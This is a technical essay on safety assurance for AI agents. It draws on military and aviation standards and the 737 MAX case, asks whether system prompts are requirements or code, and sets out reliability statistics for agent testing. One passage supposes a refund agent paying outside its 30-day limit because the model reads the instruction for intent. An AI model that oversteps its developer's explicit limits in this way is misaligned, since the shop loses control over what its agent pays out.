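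| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigor, which is the set of development and checking tasks required. At index 1, developers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires none of these tasks.

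If developers skip the tasks for index 1, the programme's manager must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. This rule would suit agents, because nobody can analyse a language model as they would analyse code. Someone with authority would have to accept the risk by name, so a developer could not treat the missing analysis as a formality.

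The control categories capture differences that matter for agents and that a tool list does not show. Suppose a hospital agent could cause a death by changing a dose. If the change takes effect at once, the index is 1. If a pharmacist must complete the change before it takes effect, and redundant, independent checks cover each hazard, the index is 2. A single person clicking "approve" would not meet that definition. Many developers would call their agents supervised because of such a click, but under the standard those agents would probably fall in category 2 at best, where the index for a possible death is still 1.

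The severity scale fits agents less well because it was written with weapons and vehicles in mind. A catastrophic accident involves death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. A loss under $100,000 is negligible unless it comes with a serious injury or more than minimal environmental damage. On this scale, the leaked medical appointment is negligible, and the agent would need only some safety testing however autonomous it was. The standard allows other definitions if the responsible department formally approves them. Khlaaf recommends the standard as a basis for AI risk assessment and uses severity categories that add harms such as discrimination and manipulation.

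The standard also has no remedy for an incomplete list of hazards. Its software process, as described in Smith's slides *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), starts with a hazard that engineers have already identified, then determines the control category, the index and the tasks. For an agent, engineers could treat each risky permission or pair of permissions as a hazard, and the control category would reflect who can step in before harm occurs.

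The 2012 edition remains the basis of the current one. The Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) is listed as the most recent version. Safety assessments must cover hazards from autonomy and AI, according to *MIL-STD 882E System Safety* from AcqNotes, a guide to US defence purchasing. A revision is under discussion. According to 2024 slides hosted by NDIA, a defence industry association, a working group had identified 62 gaps, and edition F would follow if the responsible bodies agreed, then edition G.

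### Whether analysts assign the same level

A level is of little use if two competent teams would assign different ones to the same system. *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reports problems in the car, aviation and process industries with both the validity of ratings, which may be wrong, and their reliability, since they may differ between analysts.

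*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging figure. Two safety engineers separately reviewed 3,000 hazard assessments from industrial car projects and agreed about 90% of the time. This probably overstates how often engineers would agree on a new system, because the reviewers had trained together on the definitions and difficult cases and were checking work that other engineers had already completed. Every case also involved the same malfunction, in which a car produces unrequested drive force. Analysts assessing an AI agent have no such common practice to draw on.

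Wu and colleagues then gave 1,000 of the cases to nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models described who was at risk very well, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1, but they rated severity, exposure and controllability poorly. At best, 53.3% of the resulting ASILs were correct. The best macro-F1 score for the ASILs, which gives rare grades as much weight as common ones, was 0.261 out of 1. A few fixed rules, such as rating any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist as the most severe, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

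Some errors dangerously understated the risk. Models shown three worked examples assigned no ASIL to 14.9% of the cases that deserved ASIL A, B or C. That share rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues also asked them to write out their reasoning. Models have had similar trouble with HAZOP. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that models generated made sense. Stronger models released since these tests may do better. On this evidence, a developer could use a model to suggest hazards but should not let it set the level.

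Controllability was the hardest rating, with a best score of 0.216. In one case, a car is slowing from 40 km/h as a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that nearly all drivers could avoid a collision, which made the case ASIL B. The model's rating was ASIL D, based on the assumption that many drivers could not. An agent's grade depends on a similar judgement whenever its developer counts a person who is supposed to catch mistakes as a safeguard.

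Chambers gives an example of how much that credit can matter. One worksheet for the factory vehicle starts with a navigation error once in ten years and sets a target of one collision in 100,000 years. Four safeguards then reduce the estimate to one collision in a million years. Two of these, a remote override and an emergency stop button, need an operator to notice the danger, and each is credited with a tenfold reduction. If an inattentive operator would miss both chances, only one tenfold reduction is justified, and the estimate rises to the target. According to the worksheet, the vehicle's own anomaly detection could fail together with its navigation if both learned from similar data. Removing the credit for that safeguard too would raise the estimate to ten times the target rate.

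### The 737 MAX and the attentive pilot

Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots when it rated MCAS, a flight control function on the 737 MAX. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing's engineers expected that if MCAS did this by mistake, the pilots would recognise the movement within seconds and counter it with a procedure they already knew, so they rated such a failure in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic.

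The "major" rating affected the design. Aviation rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, but MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time. According to the Indonesian investigators of the first crash, the rating also meant that Boeing did not have to do the more detailed failure analyses that the two higher classes require.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by reproducing the unwanted nose-down movement, but not the sensor failure that would cause it. The two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings, and MCAS pushed the nose down again after they had corrected it.

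The FAA let the grounded aircraft return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event and never push harder than the pilots could counter with the control column. The Safety Board recommended that assessments that rely on a quick response from pilots account for all the alerts a failure could produce. More rigorous coding would not have corrected the severity rating, and the error in the rating affected everything that depended on it.

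A developer who lowers an agent's grade because a user approves each action relies on the same kind of assumption. In the calendar example, the user approved the change but saw only the new time, not the email. The assumption is easier to test for an office agent than for an airliner, because a developer can insert wrong proposals among the normal ones and count how many of them users approve. The users must be as busy during the test as on an ordinary day. Until someone has run such a trial, it is safer to grade the agent as if nobody will catch its mistakes.

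## Whether a system prompt counts as a requirement, a design or code

Once an agent has a grade, its developer has to work out which checks apply to each part. The system prompt is harder to classify than the tools because it describes what the agent should do, like a requirement, but is also part of the running product, like code. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes prompts as having a dual role between specification and execution that fits no established category.

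### Why the label matters

Suppose a shop's agent handles refunds, and its system prompt contains the line "refund only purchases made within 30 days". Under DO-178C, the developer's duties would depend on what kind of item the line is:

| If the line is | The developer must |
|---|---|
| A requirement | Check that it is accurate, unambiguous and testable; link it to the system requirement behind it; derive tests from it |
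| Design (a low-level requirement) | Show that it complies with the requirement above it; make it detailed enough to code from; send new decisions to the safety engineers |
| Code | Show that it complies with the design; measure how much of it the tests exercise |
| Configuration data | Define its permitted form and values; check each value; show that the program handles every permitted value |

A system prompt needs version control however it is classified. The classification matters most at low assurance levels. Level D requires no checks of source code, so a developer who classified the prompt as code could leave it unreviewed, but would have to check every line if it were classified as a requirement.

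### As a requirement or a design

Reviewers who treated the refund line as a requirement would probably send it back because it doesn't specify whether the customer must ask or the shop must pay within 30 days, or whether the thirtieth day counts. "Only" could mean that the agent must refund every recent purchase, or just that it must not refund older ones. A better version would be "the agent shall not issue a refund if the customer asks more than 30 calendar days after the purchase date in the order record". Testers can check it with requests on days 29, 30 and 31 and one for an order with no date. The developer can also link it to the shop's returns policy.

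A developer can do all of this work because none of it depends on how the model reads the text. Normally, programmers then implement the requirement in a design and code that reviewers can compare with it. Here, the sentence goes straight to the model, so reviewers have no design or code to inspect. Testers can still compare the agent's behaviour with the requirement, which is roughly what Level D requires, but they can't do the checks on internals that begin at Level C.

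If the line counts as design, it refines a broader requirement, such as "the agent shall pay only the refunds that the shop's policy allows". A reviewer can check that it does, and that other lines cover the rest of the policy. But a low-level requirement must be detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further information. The prompt is less detailed than that, and the model fills in the rest while it handles a request. If the model treats a replacement item as restarting the 30 days, it has in effect added a derived requirement, which DO-178C would require developers to send to the safety engineers. Developers can't do that here, because the model adds the requirement in the middle of a conversation and may interpret the line differently in the next one.

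Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how models fill such gaps. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements. Compliance was 22.6% lower on average when a requirement was left unstated. In 41.1% of cases, the three models, from 2024 and early 2025, still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as the refund rule.

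### As code

Changing one word in the prompt can change what the agent pays out, which is a good reason to treat the prompt as code. But structural coverage is meaningless for a prompt, because the model receives the whole prompt with every request. A single test would "execute" every line and achieve full statement coverage while showing almost nothing about how the agent behaves.

A developer could instead count the instructions that made a difference in at least one test. The refund line would need one request inside the 30 days and one outside, much like decision coverage. These tests are worth running, but they cannot show that the model compared two dates, because it may have responded to the customer's tone or to the word "old".

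Mutation testing runs into a similar problem. Engineers deliberately introduce faults into a program and count how many the tests detect. The equivalent for a prompt would be to delete the refund line and rerun the tests. If ordinary code still passes, the tests are usually too weak, but an agent might pass because the model follows the rule without being told. Yang and colleagues found that models did this for 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts.

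Both measures work normally on the software around the model, though developers often test it too little. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, studied ten open-source agent systems and picked out the code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a tool request and runs the tool. On average, the developers' tests ran 44.27% of the lines in this code and detected 33.60% of the artificial faults. Line coverage ranged from 5.39% in one system to 92.83% in another, so high coverage is achievable. The team's own generated tests found 122 bugs, 69 of which the systems' developers had confirmed. A developer may spend weeks on the wording of the refund line without testing the code that passes the refund amount to the tool.

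### As configuration data

In DO-178C, a parameter data item is data that influences how a program behaves without changing the program itself. A typical example is a table of limits that lets the same software run on several types of aircraft. A system prompt fits this description well, since a developer can replace it without changing the model.

The standard lets developers verify the data separately from the program only if they have shown that the program correctly handles every data file of the permitted form, and if they can verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Engineers can meet both conditions when the data is a whole number of days between 0 and 365. A prompt can be any text, and nobody can show that a model handles every text correctly. The developer therefore has to test the prompt and the model as a single item.

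The rules for managing such data do apply to the prompt. The developer can give the prompt its own version number, record who approved it, and list the model versions with which it has passed its tests. The developer can also move the number 30 out of the prompt. If the refund tool reads the limit from a table and compares the dates itself, the limit is a true parameter data item, and the developer can meet every obligation that comes with it.

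### The comparison with a compiler

People sometimes describe a prompt as a program written in English and the model as its compiler or interpreter. A compiler translates source code into machine code before the product ships, while an interpreter executes the source code as the product runs. If the comparison held, developers could review the prompt as they review source code and assume that the model would carry it out correctly.

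Aviation developers can mostly trust a compiler because they test the program it produces, and that same program is the one that flies. At Level A, they also check machine code that has no counterpart in the source. A tool needs formal qualification only if developers rely on its output without checking it. Holloway and Graydon note that the committee behind DO-178C created a separate document, DO-330, for tool qualification.

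DO-330 has five tool qualification levels (TQLs). A tool needs TQL-1 if it writes part of a Level A program and nobody checks its output. Its developers must do about as much work as for Level A software, including MC/DC testing of the tool's own code. A tool that could miss an error in other work but not introduce one needs TQL-4 or TQL-5. At TQL-5, users may treat the tool as a black box and test it against a description of what it has to do.

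A language model would fail at the first step of qualification, which is to set requirements for what the tool must do with its inputs. A tester can tell a compiler fault from a programmer's mistake because the definition of the programming language specifies what `days <= 30` means. No document specifies what a model must do with "refund only purchases made within 30 days", so if the agent pays a refund on day 31 because day 30 was a public holiday, one reviewer may blame the model and another the wording.

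The model also runs at a different stage from the tools DO-330 covers. People use those tools to develop or check software before release, whereas the model interprets the prompt again for every request after release. It is closer to an interpreter installed on the aircraft, which is part of the airborne software and would itself have to meet DO-178C at the assurance level of the function it runs. Developers can keep the model version fixed and turn off random sampling so that identical requests usually get the same answer, but they still won't know how the model will treat a request worded differently.

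The comparison works better for a model that people use before release. It could translate the refund line into a few lines of date-checking code, which engineers would review and test like any other code. The model would need no qualification, because people would check everything it wrote.

The requirements checker in ELISA's slides is a similar case. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a tool by whether it could introduce or miss an error and by how likely someone is to notice. Because the project relies on the surrounding process to catch the checker's mistakes, it expects the lowest tool confidence level, which requires no qualification. The project also forbids using the checker's findings as the only evidence that requirements are adequate. A refund agent could not get the same rating unless something checked its decision before the refund was paid.

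### How developers manage prompts

Developers have managed prompts more loosely than they could under any of the four labels. Tafreshipour and colleagues examined 1,262 prompt changes made up to August 2024 in 243 open-source projects. Each project had at least ten contributors and six months of active development. Only 21.9% of the changes were documented in the commit message, and some of those messages read only "Update prompts". Some changes introduced contradictions into the prompt or did not change the model's responses as intended.

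Prompts can also become very long. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of deployed agents, found that 51.5% had prompts of under 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but 12.1% had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words. The developers interviewed said the long prompts often grew as people added policies and exceptions. A line about refunds may therefore be one of hundreds written by different people.

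*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) reports that developers test agents mostly with ordinary regression tests, which check that old functions still work. Tests of behaviour that involves several tool calls, or of instructions hidden in untrusted text, are much less systematic. Traceability is even less developed. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda, still lists linking prompts to requirements, design, code and tests as an open problem.

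### How one edit affects other instructions

Long prompts make traceability harder because the instructions affect one another. When Yang and colleagues gave models one requirement at a time, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and a smaller Llama model 79.7%. Some of the requirements conflicted, but compliance with others fell for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3%. Newer models probably cope better with long prompts. Still, a developer who adds a line about gift cards cannot assume that the refund line works as before, although a programmer could usually make that assumption about existing code after adding an unrelated function.

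The same experiments give some support for writing requirements down. Compliance with an unstated requirement varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice the figure for stated ones. After Yang and colleagues controlled for conflicts between requirements, the standard deviation was 7.9% for unstated requirements and 0.8% for stated ones. The prompts differed in content as well as wording, so these results do not isolate the effect of a small rewording. Rabanser and colleagues reworded task instructions without changing their meaning, and many of the agents they tested did worse, but they did not test this on system prompts.

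### What a model upgrade does to a working prompt

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept prompts fixed and changed only the model. The models had to grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage of text answers a search query, and the researchers compared the grades with those of human assessors on two test sets. They counted a judgement as broken if the older model had matched the human grade and the newer one did not. With the simpler of their two prompts, they found:

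| Upgrade | Correct before | Correct after | Judgements broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 56–60% | 36–39% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58–59% | 43–49% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23–24% | 36–41% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 43–44% | 48–53% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45–52% | 47–51% | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues describe the last column as a share of the judgements that the older model got right. That cannot be correct for the first row, because losing 28% of them would lower accuracy by about 16 percentage points, but it fell by about 21. The figures must be shares of all judgements, so the upgrade to GPT-5 mini broke about half of the correct ones. The Llama upgrade also broke some correct judgements, even though the newer model was much better overall.

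The second prompt made the model answer a fixed set of questions about each passage before grading it. With this prompt, the GPT upgrade did less damage (11.5%), but the move to Gemini 3.5 Flash did more (11.5%, up from 4.8%). More detailed instructions therefore do not reliably protect against damage from a model change.

Many prompts hold up better after a model upgrade than those for grading search results, which is a narrow task with fine distinctions. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a company's search product whose prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. Yang and colleagues compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that compliance with a requirement got worse in 22.9% of cases. Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones.

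Developers would need to retest less if they could predict which answers a new model will change. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for measurable signs, such as the new model's confidence, that would identify the answers an upgrade breaks. No single sign worked across all six updates and six benchmarks. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to keep the same model version where they can and to rerun their tests after any update, even a minor one.

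A well-chosen sample of tests can estimate an agent's average success rate for less money than rerunning all of them. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), running 100 of 500 programming tasks cut the cost of testing one agent from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points. Such a sample is useful during development, but it is a poor substitute for the full set before a release, because the omitted tests might include the only one for the refund rule.

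### Where the instructions run out

The prompt is also only part of the specification, because a developer who uses a model inherits the training company's views on how the model should treat instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use "good judgment" when their instructions do not explicitly address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that under the revised Spec, OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both.

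Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against two opposite errors: following instructions only literally, which fails in cases their writers did not anticipate, and privately deciding what people "really" want, which replaces their judgement with the model's. The Spec applies the same approach to developers' instructions.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on day 31 because the shop's website was down on day 30. A literal reading of the prompt forbids the refund. The shop's owner might well want to pay it, and a model trained to look for the intent behind an instruction might issue it. Paying can be good service, but the developer can no longer tell from the prompt alone what the agent is supposed to do, and a tester can't tell whether to mark the refund as a failure. The shop has to settle such cases in a separate requirement, for instance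 that exceptions always go to a member of staff.

A supplier can also change its part of the specification without the developer changing anything. In the October revision, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from the level that only OpenAI can set to one that users can override, though Mowshowitz reports an assessment that this changes little in practice. The Spec also does not describe exactly how the models behave. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

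### A trace that developers can use

A workable arrangement keeps the requirements in a separate list and treats the prompt as configuration data that helps to satisfy them. Yang and colleagues recommend something close to this. Developers would maintain one stable list of everything the agent must do, test all of it in the background, and choose for each model which items the prompt needs to state. An unstated requirement then still has an entry and a test. The links for the refund rule might look like this:

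| Item | Entry for the refund rule |
|---|---|
| Source | The shop's returns policy |
| Requirement | No refund if the customer asks more than 30 calendar days after the purchase date in the order record; exceptions go to staff |
| Code | The refund tool compares the two dates and blocks late refunds |
| Parameter data | Limit = 30 days |
| Prompt | "Refund only purchases made within 30 days", with its version number |
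| Tests of the tool | Requests on days 30 and 31; a missing date; full coverage of the decision |
| Tests of the agent | The same dates in many different conversations, including customers who plead for an exception |
| Valid for | The named versions of the model, prompt and tools |

The links through the tool are as strong as in any other software, because a reviewer can read the date check and see that it implements the requirement. The link through the prompt is weaker, because a reviewer can confirm that the line is meant to satisfy the requirement but needs test results to know how often it does. Those results are no longer valid when the model or any part of the prompt changes.

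The prompt line is still useful when the tool enforces the rule, because without it the agent might promise a refund that the tool then blocks. Some requirements, such as "be considerate to customers who have had a bereavement", have no entry in the code row. The developer can trace these to a line of the prompt and a set of test conversations, and can claim that the agent meets them only as far as the tests support it.

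## Whether agent failures are random enough to be measured

When no code enforces a requirement, test results are the main evidence that an agent meets it. To turn those results into a failure rate, engineers need to know how the failures occur. Safety standards classify failures as random or systematic, but agent failures do not fit neatly into either category. An agent may handle a request correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, which looks like a random failure. It may also fail on a particular request nearly every time, as a program with a coding fault does.

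Suppose two agents each fail on 1% of requests. The first has a 1% chance of failing on any given request. The second always fails on a particular 1% of requests and never fails on the rest.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 300 runs of one request include a failure | 95% | 1% |
| Chance that 300 different requests, run once each, include a failure | 95% | 95% |
| Failure rate if three runs vote on each answer | About 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 100 |
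| What the developer can do | Repeat the run and compare answers | Find the request and send it to a person |

A tester who repeats one request will almost certainly miss the second agent's failures, however long the test goes on. Requests drawn at random from real use reveal both agents' failures equally well. The zero-failure calculation can therefore work even if all of an agent's failures are systematic, as long as each run uses a newly drawn request.

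### What repeated runs reveal about real agents

Real agents fail consistently on some tasks and intermittently on others. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 tried each task ten times. It succeeded every time on about 36% of the tasks, failed every time on about 22%, and had mixed results on about 42%. Turning off random sampling does not remove the variation. Rabanser and colleagues turned it off where the models allowed it, and attributed the remaining differences between runs to causes such as rounding errors and the load on the supplier's servers.

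Statisticians describe the mixture with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 for the first agent in the table and 1 for the second. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran each question 64 times and found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on the GAIA tasks. On the hardest tasks, ρ was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, so the better model's results depended more on the question and less on chance. Voice agents vary more from run to run, and ρ was no higher than 0.31 on any measure in *EVA-Bench* (2026). At the other extreme, on one type of analytical task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right.

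The correlation determines how much a repeated run is worth. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, use a standard formula for the number of independent observations that n correlated ones are equivalent to:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Running one question 64 times gives a tester as much information about the overall failure rate as running 1.3 different questions once each if ρ is 0.77, or 3.2 if ρ is 0.30. More runs of the same question can never raise this number above 1/ρ.

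A tester with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on more tasks rather than more runs of each task. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. But a new task costs more than another run of an existing one. If a person needs half an hour to write a task and check its correct answer, the 30,000 tasks that would rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take one person about eight years to prepare, while running them might cost $3,000.

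### Nine substances and 267 runs

A November 2026 study shows how far the number of runs can mislead. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, three models read pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for each substance. An answer was correct only if the list matched the agency's record exactly. Each model read the pages for nine substances ten times, and the researchers discarded three of the 270 runs because of server errors. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The other seven were harder:

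| Model | Failed runs | Substances with any failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0 of 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 1 of 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 3 of 7 |

Qwen's failures were systematic. It failed all ten runs on each of three substances, leaving out one statement every time. Gemini failed on only one substance, returning an empty list in seven runs and the right answer in three. A 10% failure rate describes Gemini poorly, because a user who never asks about that substance might see no failures, while a user who works with it every day would see them most of the time.

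GPT-5-mini's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. If its 70 runs were independent, they would rule out failure rates above about 4% with 95% confidence, but if each substance counts only once, they rule out only rates above 35%. The paper puts the effective sample size for the whole experiment between 9 and 267. Even 9 may be too high for predicting performance on other chemicals, because the researchers chose the nine substances by hand.

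The remedy is to test more substances. That takes fairly little work for this task, because the agency has already published the correct answers. A company testing a refund agent would have to work out the right outcome for each new case itself.

### Why voting helps less than it should

A majority vote among the three models, which kept each hazard statement that at least two reported, corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. The remaining failure occurred when a server error removed Gemini's answer and Qwen omitted a statement, leaving that statement without a majority.

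GPT-5-mini alone had no failures, however, so the vote did not clearly beat the best model and mainly protected against the weakest one. The estimated failure rate was 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini and 1.2% to 5.0% for the vote. Both ranges are probably too narrow because they treat the runs as independent. By the study's calculation, voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini if the voting step itself failed on 5% of requests.

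Voting may also have worked by luck, since Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same substance. Gemini failed on one of the seven substances and Qwen on three, so by chance they would have no failures in common four times out of seven. Larger tests suggest that models often share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

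More fundamentally, voting among copies of one model removes only the failures that vary from run to run, and the developer pays for every additional copy. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that the result converges on the model's most common answer to each question, so if that answer is wrong, extra copies only make the error more certain. In their tests of 13 small open-weight models, voting by up to 30 copies that answered directly gained almost nothing.

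A developer can still choose how many votes an action needs. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 models to set the threshold according to how harmful a wrong acceptance or a wrong rejection would be. An irreversible payment might need unanimous approval. Because models tend to fail on the same cases, some error remains even with a very large committee.

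### When one test resembles the next

Tests can also be related when every request is different. A tester may write 50 requests from one template, or run them against the same simulated customer. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, work out what this does to a clean record. Let x be the probability of failure on a demand and λ the probability that one failure follows another. The chance of n successes in a row is then

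(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1)

If the tests are independent, λ equals x and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. An agent that fails on 1% of requests then has a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. If failures cluster and λ is 0.9, that chance rises to 73%. If λ is 1, the chance is 99% for any number of tests, because every test repeats the result of the first.

Few assessors know λ, but they can say how much they doubt that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation, and they choose the most pessimistic prior that fits this belief. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the assessor's confidence grows with the first clean tests, peaks and then falls towards zero. A very long clean record starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the grader cannot detect failures. Confidence keeps growing only if the assessor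 can rule out positive correlation.

A developer can reduce the correlation by resetting the agent's memory and data before each test and drawing requests individually instead of in batches. The developer can also plant known errors among the results to check that the tests detect them. Neither step takes much effort, but resetting the agent hides problems that build up over time. Daniels and Tudor note that running a million copies of a program for an hour does not show that it will work for two hours. They also describe a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. An agent that keeps a memory for weeks therefore needs some tests that last for weeks, and each of those provides only one independent result.

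### Whose requests the tests represent

A failure rate also depends on who is using the agent. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that developers should state reliability for a particular group of users and conditions of use. The paper is a research agenda with no new experiments, and it leaves full agents to later work. In one of its examples, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who sends nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see about 13% of answers fail, while a user with the opposite mix would see about 41% fail.

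The wording of a request can also affect how often a model fails. Zhao cites an experiment in which one model's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats that meant the same thing. Testers therefore need to know how users phrase their requests as well as how often they make each one. Results for a request that a tester wrote in neat sentences may not hold for the same request typed on a phone.

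Developers can use logs to estimate a range for the mix of requests. *More Agents, More Reliable?* describes a method that takes m requests of one type in a log of M and puts that type's expected share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where a larger s makes the estimate more cautious. If s is 2 and none of 98 logged requests involves a bereaved customer, such requests could still make up 2% of use. In the chemical study, letting the share of easier substances vary between 5% and 35% widened the range for the vote's failure rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The shortage of evidence about the models added more uncertainty than the mix did.

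If users start making a different mix of requests, the developer can recalculate the overall rate from the results for each type of request, without new tests. A developer who does not know the mix can instead show that the agent meets the target on every type. For ten types and a target of 1 in 1,000, this takes about 30,000 failure-free runs instead of 3,000. Neither method helps with a type of request that nobody thought to include, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

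All of these methods work only if users are not trying to make the agent fail, because an attacker who finds one failing request can send it every time.

### When the supplier changes the model

A measured failure rate applies only to the version tested, and upgrades can break prompts that worked before. Developers can keep a named version fixed, but they don't control everything that runs under that name. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), suppliers change model weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address that customers' programs call.

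In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by monitoring 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They sent each service a single letter and compared the probabilities the model assigned to possible first tokens of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in services that run open-weight models. Monitoring a service this way costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway returned the necessary probabilities. The method also cannot show whether a change affects safety, or whether the supplier changed the model or just the hardware.

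*RADE* (2026) recommends running both a stored set of tests and a fresh one after a change to an agent, and measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs between the old and new versions. If the comparison covers every outcome that matters, the failure rate cannot rise by more than this share. This method saves little testing, because a developer needs about 3,000 unchanged outcomes to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 have changed. An agent that varies from run to run will also show differences between two runs of the same version.

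Frequent changes therefore limit how much evidence can accumulate about an agent. If a company's agent handles 10,000 requests a month and its model is replaced after three months, even a perfect record would rule out only failure rates above 1 in 10,000 before the count had to restart. The Airbus A320 family built up its 100 million hours over decades, and its software changed much more slowly.

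### Graders that err and failures that averages hide

A grader that wrongly flags one good run in 1,000 will flag about 30 in a test of 30,000, and a person can check those in a day. Missed failures are harder to find. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the runs the grader approved contain a failure, a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 of them and find no failures.

Using several language models as graders adds little accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model, because the strongest graders shared most of their mistakes. Zhao warns that agreement between graders cannot reveal a bias they share, so some cases need an expert's verdict.

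Testing a grader on planted failures takes less work. If it catches all of 299 planted failures, its developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 failures of that kind. The test doesn't cover kinds of failure the developer didn't think of. Conventional code is a better grader for any rule it can check. For example, a program can compare every payment in every run with the list of approved recipients, using very little computation. A developer could also build the same rule into a guard, so the failures that are easiest to measure are often ones the developer can prevent.

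Severe failures can disappear in an average, so Zhao proposes counting failures separately by severity. In an invented example, a company accepts a billing agent only if it is 95% confident that serious failures, such as disclosing private data, occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The tests give an estimate of 1.8%, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9%, so the company does not accept the agent.

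Separate limits require more tests because severe failures are rarer. Testers can reduce the number by running risky requests more often than they occur in real use and weighting the results by how often those requests actually occur. If risky requests make up 2% of use, 3,000 of them without a severe failure show that such requests add less than 1 in 50,000 to the overall rate of severe failures. The other 98% of requests still need testing, unless code makes a severe failure impossible there.

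### How far the case for measurement holds

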